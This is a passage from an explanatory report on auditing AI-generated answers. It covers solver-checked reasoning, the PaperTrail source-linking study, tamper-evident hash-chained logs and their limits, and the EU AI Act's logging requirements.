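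The paper supports its design with worked examples but gives no measured error rate for the program's decisions or for the people who approve assumptions. Human approval can be unreliable. The people who labelled the news claims for VeriTrail often disagreed, and Moghaddam notes that officials who work with automated recommendations tend to rely on them too much. A reviewer who has approved 50 sensible assumptions in a row may not read the next one carefully.

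### What checking costs

The pass rates in the VeriCoT experiment show how much a strict policy would give up. Here is what happened to every 100 tax questions, rounded to whole answers:

| | Reasoning passed | Reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 13 | 67 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 18 |

A system that gave only answers with a proof would avoid 18 of the 20 wrong answers but also withhold 67 of the 80 correct ones. Current models would probably do better. Revising the reasoning raised the pass rate from 15% to 25%, but few tax offices would accept a tool that withholds three-quarters of its answers. They could more easily use the check to sort answers, so that staff see the proved ones with their premises and examine the others in full.

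Reporting failure can still be the right response, because an admitted failure is more useful to an auditor than a valid proof of the wrong problem. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites a study of 303 logic problems in which models tended to report failure rather than force a proof that misrepresented the problem.

How much review work a developer can save depends on the kind of inference. The rule for joining an award to a collaboration is the same for all 97 winners, so a person can approve it once and a program can apply it to every name. Date comparisons work the same way once someone has chosen which date to use. A count needs a separate premise about each list's completeness, and whoever approves it has to know how that list was compiled.

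A solver helps least with generalisations and causal claims. To prove that the Best Actor award led more American directors to work with Firth, the model would need a premise such as "if an actor works with more American directors after an award, the award caused the increase". The proof would pass the solver's check, but the premise would be as open to dispute as the original claim.

Some systems give such premises a score instead of a source. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about cause and effect without any documents. A model proposes a chain of causes, and a model then estimates a confidence that each cause affects the next. The program multiplies these estimates and discards chains with a low result. For Firth, the chain might run from the award to fame, then to more offers, then to more American directors. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, it would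 score 0.65.

Lan and colleagues call this reasoning auditable, and a reader can see each link and object to it. The method also produced more correct answers than the approaches they compared it with. But all three numbers come from a model's estimates, and the record contains no document or data that a reader could use to settle an objection.

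## What a reviewer can do with the record

A record with good evidence for every claim is of little use if reviewers don't open it, or if reading it doesn't change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that few researchers have studied how experts use links to sources in practice. They built an interface with unusually detailed links and tested whether it changed what people did.

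### The PaperTrail experiment

In PaperTrail, a user asks a model questions about a set of scientific papers. A second model splits the papers and each answer into claims and matches them. The user can see which of the answer's claims have a match in the papers and which relevant claims the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't show. The matches are the second model's judgment about support, so they don't establish that the answering model used the matched passages.

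The 26 participants, all scientists and engineers at NASA, each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, in an order that varied between people. In the simpler interface, clicking on a highlighted sentence opened the source passage, much as citations work in commercial chatbots.

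| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept about as much of its text as they did with the other interface. The researchers logged the time each person spent, but their comparison of the two interfaces doesn't include it. Time was clearly a problem, because the researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned time pressure in their comments, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of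 the short time constraint."

The study doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch errors, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words changed, not whether the text improved. Suppose a draft has 150 words after removing common ones such as "the", and one of them wrongly calls Tom Hooper "American". An editor who corrects only that word gets a similarity score of 0.993, which looks like almost complete reliance on the model, while one who rewrites half the draft for style and keeps the error gets about 0.5. It is also unclear whether the lower trust was an improvement, because that depends on how many errors the model made.

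The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants. Some had rushed through without using the interface's features, some had typed gibberish, and others had given up on the source information because the system was too slow. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the interface, but people who are too busy to open the record will also be common in real offices.

PaperTrail's matches can be wrong too. In a separate test of claim extraction, its model found 62% of the reference claims in one dataset and 88% in another. If it misses a claim in a paper, it may flag a correct statement in the answer as unsupported. A user can't easily tell this from a real error by the answering model, and after a few false alarms may reasonably start to ignore the flags.

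### Do sources help at all?

PaperTrail's comparison condition already had citations, so the experiment tested whether more detailed links add anything. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise other experiments on whether citations help at all. In one of these, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This is encouraging for provenance, and a reason to be wary of replacing a link to a source with the model's account of its reasoning.

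Other kinds of warning have had mixed results. In a 2025 study, Bo, Wan and Anderson found that a simple disclaimer kept on screen can be effective. Marking the words the model was uncertain about, or withholding its direct answer, also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. But these measures often took more time and didn't reliably help people judge when to rely on the model. Another laboratory study found that highlighting a model's confidence did help users catch errors.

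These results don't settle how well a professional auditor would do with a full provenance record. The NASA participants were writers trying to finish a text, whereas an auditor looks for faults and may have days to do it. A more direct experiment would give auditors answers with known errors, such as the claim that Tom Ford directed Colin Firth's winning performance. One group would get only the answers, another would also get citations, and a third would also get the premises and rule behind each step. The researchers could then compare how many errors each group found, how many correct claims it rejected, and how long it took.

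### Making changes to a log detectable

A reviewer who does open the record needs some assurance that nobody has altered it. The company that runs the model usually keeps the log, and may be the party under investigation. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code. In a chain, each event's hash also depends on the previous one:

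```
hash1 = SHA-256(event1 + "GENESIS")
hash2 = SHA-256(event2 + hash1)
hash3 = SHA-256(event3 + hash2)
```

The hash chain starts from a fixed value, "GENESIS", and uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Suppose event 1 is a request for Hooper's nationality, event 2 is an empty result, and event 3 is the answer "Hooper is American". If the company later edits event 2 to make it look as if the graph had returned "American", a reviewer can recompute the chain and find that event 2 no longer matches its stored hash.

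Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that works this way. It records events from training, deployment and daily use in a single log, along with people's decisions, such as who approved a model, for what purpose and on what conditions. An organisation can then require approval before every deployment and have a program check that the approval came first. In the unsuitable mortgage case, Ojewale and colleagues note that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

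*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that records six kinds of event: a source, a retrieval, a transformation of data, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each event links to the earlier events it depends on. When a reviewer selects a conclusion, the software follows these links backwards, lists every recorded event it depends on and shows whether the chain is intact.

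The protection takes little computing time. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani tampered with logs in 2,000 trials by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events, and the software detected every change. Detection follows from the mathematics of the chain, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works.

However, someone who controls the storage can change an event and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible fault in the chain. Anyone can also delete the last event in a simple chain without breaking the rest, because no later hash depends on it. The company can address both problems by regularly giving its latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. A reviewer can then compare the company's chain with the outside copy. Nakrani leaves this to future work.

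Digital signatures instead help establish who wrote an entry. PROV's bundles can name the author of a record, and a signature makes that name hard to forge if the author keeps the signing key secret. For example, if the database operator signs its own log of requests, the company running the model can't invent a lookup. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations reluctant to share their logs could publish signed references to particular entries, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that two companies' records fit together without reading either company's confidential data.

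### How a hash chain protects a false link

Neither hashes nor signatures establish that an entry was true when someone wrote it. In AuditWeave, the program that records an event also supplies its links. A developer could record the false derivation from the PROV example like this:

```
rec = Recorder()
s3  = rec.source("(Tom Hooper, nationality, British)", content_hash=...)
d   = rec.decision("Tom Hooper is American", [s3.id])
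assert rec.trail.verify().ok
```

The third line links the claim to a graph statement that the agent never read and that contradicts the claim. The last line checks the chain, which succeeds because the check only recomputes hashes. A reviewer who selects the claim would get that statement as evidence, along with confirmation that the record is intact. The confirmation is accurate because nobody has changed the false link since the developer wrote it.

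The chain also prevents anyone from quietly correcting the mistake. Removing the link would look like tampering, so the developer has to add a new event that withdraws it. This is right for an audit log, because a later reviewer can see both the error and the correction. But the software must display the two events together, or a reviewer who opens the original may never learn of the withdrawal.

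Nakrani states that AuditWeave assumes honest recording and does not check whether the information is true. Wang and colleagues warn that even with stronger protection, a trace with certified integrity can contain a wrong judgment about support. A reader may take "verified" to mean more than it does, just as "valid" can mislead in PROV.

A link can also be accurate but too broad to help a reviewer. AuditWeave's tool for retrieval systems links a conclusion to the model's output, the output to the retrieval, and the retrieval to every source it selected. If an agent retrieved statements about all 97 Best Actor winners, the tool would link any single claim to the statements about all 97.

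### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain can reveal that someone deleted a recorded event, but not that the software failed to record an event. This matters most when a reviewer wants to use a missing record as evidence that something didn't happen, for example that the agent never looked up Hooper's nationality.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a log has captured. Wang and colleagues list trace completeness among four measures that still need a proper definition. Because nobody can count the events missing from an ordinary log, they suggest running the system in a controlled setting where a reference program records everything, then comparing the two logs. An easier check, which covers only part of the problem, is to compare the agent's log with the database's own log and look for requests that appear in only one.

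To protect customers' privacy, the component in Ojewale and colleagues' library that monitors a running model deliberately records hashes of each request and response instead of the full text. It also records the response time and, optionally, a short preview. If a customer has kept an exact copy of an answer, a reviewer can compute its hash and confirm that the system sent it. Without such a copy, the reviewer can check the answer's claims only if the company has kept the full text, because nobody can recover the text from the hash.

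Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging such details in preference to raw text, with references to fuller records under stricter access controls. This works well for establishing which model was running, but an auditor checking whether "the applicant's income is too low" has support needs the sentence and its source. The company therefore has to keep the fuller records for as long as customers can complain. Wang and colleagues note that privacy and integrity conflict here, because an outside reviewer may need to check the material a company removes for privacy.

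### Running the system again

When the log is incomplete, a reviewer may learn more by repeating the run. This is easy for an answer computed by a database query, if someone has kept the query and the version of the graph it ran on.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that developers version prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, and record the time and author of every change. To rerun an answer, a reviewer would need the versions used to produce it and the model itself, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Even identical inputs can produce different outputs, as Selvam and Ghosh found with GPT-5.4's citations. A rerun can therefore show how the system tends to behave, but it can't replace the record of the original run.

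Rerunning a model is mainly useful for testing which statements it used. If the prompt contained 97 statements, removing them one at a time takes 97 runs, or 970 with ten runs per statement to allow for randomness. That is feasible for one disputed answer but too expensive for every answer a company produces.

Wang and colleagues explain that several dependency graphs may be defensible for the same run, so a test can't simply compare a system's record with a single correct one. One option they discuss is to keep only a minimal set of links that explains the output. For Steven Spielberg, who qualifies through both Tom Hanks and Daniel Day-Lewis, that record would include only one route, although the database used both. Another option is to have several people label the links and give more weight to the links they agree on.

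### No benchmark for the whole chain

A company choosing between two provenance systems has no standard test for comparing the quality of their records. None of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed covers the complete chain, from evidence and tool results to the final answer and any later repair.

Of the 25 entries in their catalogue, four get full marks for labelling which evidence supports a claim and 16 for releasing traces of what the agent did, but none gets full marks for both. Citation benchmarks mostly start from a finished answer and its sources, while agent benchmarks mostly score whether the task succeeded or whether an attack got through. A developer can therefore test a system's citations on one benchmark and its tool use on another without learning whether its record connects them correctly.

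A suitable benchmark for the Ford answer would have to include the text of all four steps and a label marking the third as made from the second but not supported by it. It would also have to let researchers rerun the agent with a statement removed. Writing more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Labeling takes a lot of work because people have to read the whole run, and they will sometimes disagree.

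Protection against tampering is just as poorly covered. Wang and colleagues found no mention of hash chains, signatures or similar guarantees in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they compared, including PROV-AGENT. The developers may have left such features out of their papers, but a buyer shouldn't assume they exist. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it could have missed a benchmark or a better-protected system. AuditWeave, for example, is not among the systems it compares.

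### What the EU's AI Act requires

Many companies will keep logs because the law requires it. The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

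The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the sensitive fields. These rules could well cover a system that screens job applicants, but presumably not one that answers questions about film directors.

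A company can satisfy Article 12 by logging events, provided it logs the right ones. Ojewale and colleagues interpret the article's purpose as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. A log of only start and stop times probably wouldn't allow that. But the article doesn't require a justification for each claim in a model's output. Suppose a screening system rejects an applicant because "she has no driving licence". The log could meet the duty by recording the time, the model version and the files the system retrieved, without identifying any sentence that supports the claim. Other parts of the Act or national law may separately entitle the applicant to an explanation.

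Using a hash chain doesn't settle whether a particular AuditWeave log complies with a given rule. Nakrani leaves that decision to auditors and lawyers.

Developers also lack detailed guidance on what to log. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows the EU's harmonised technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that this delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The standards bodies published the first standard in October 2026, but it covers quality management, and the others are still in development. A developer who wants to log the evidence for each claim therefore has no finished standard to follow yet.
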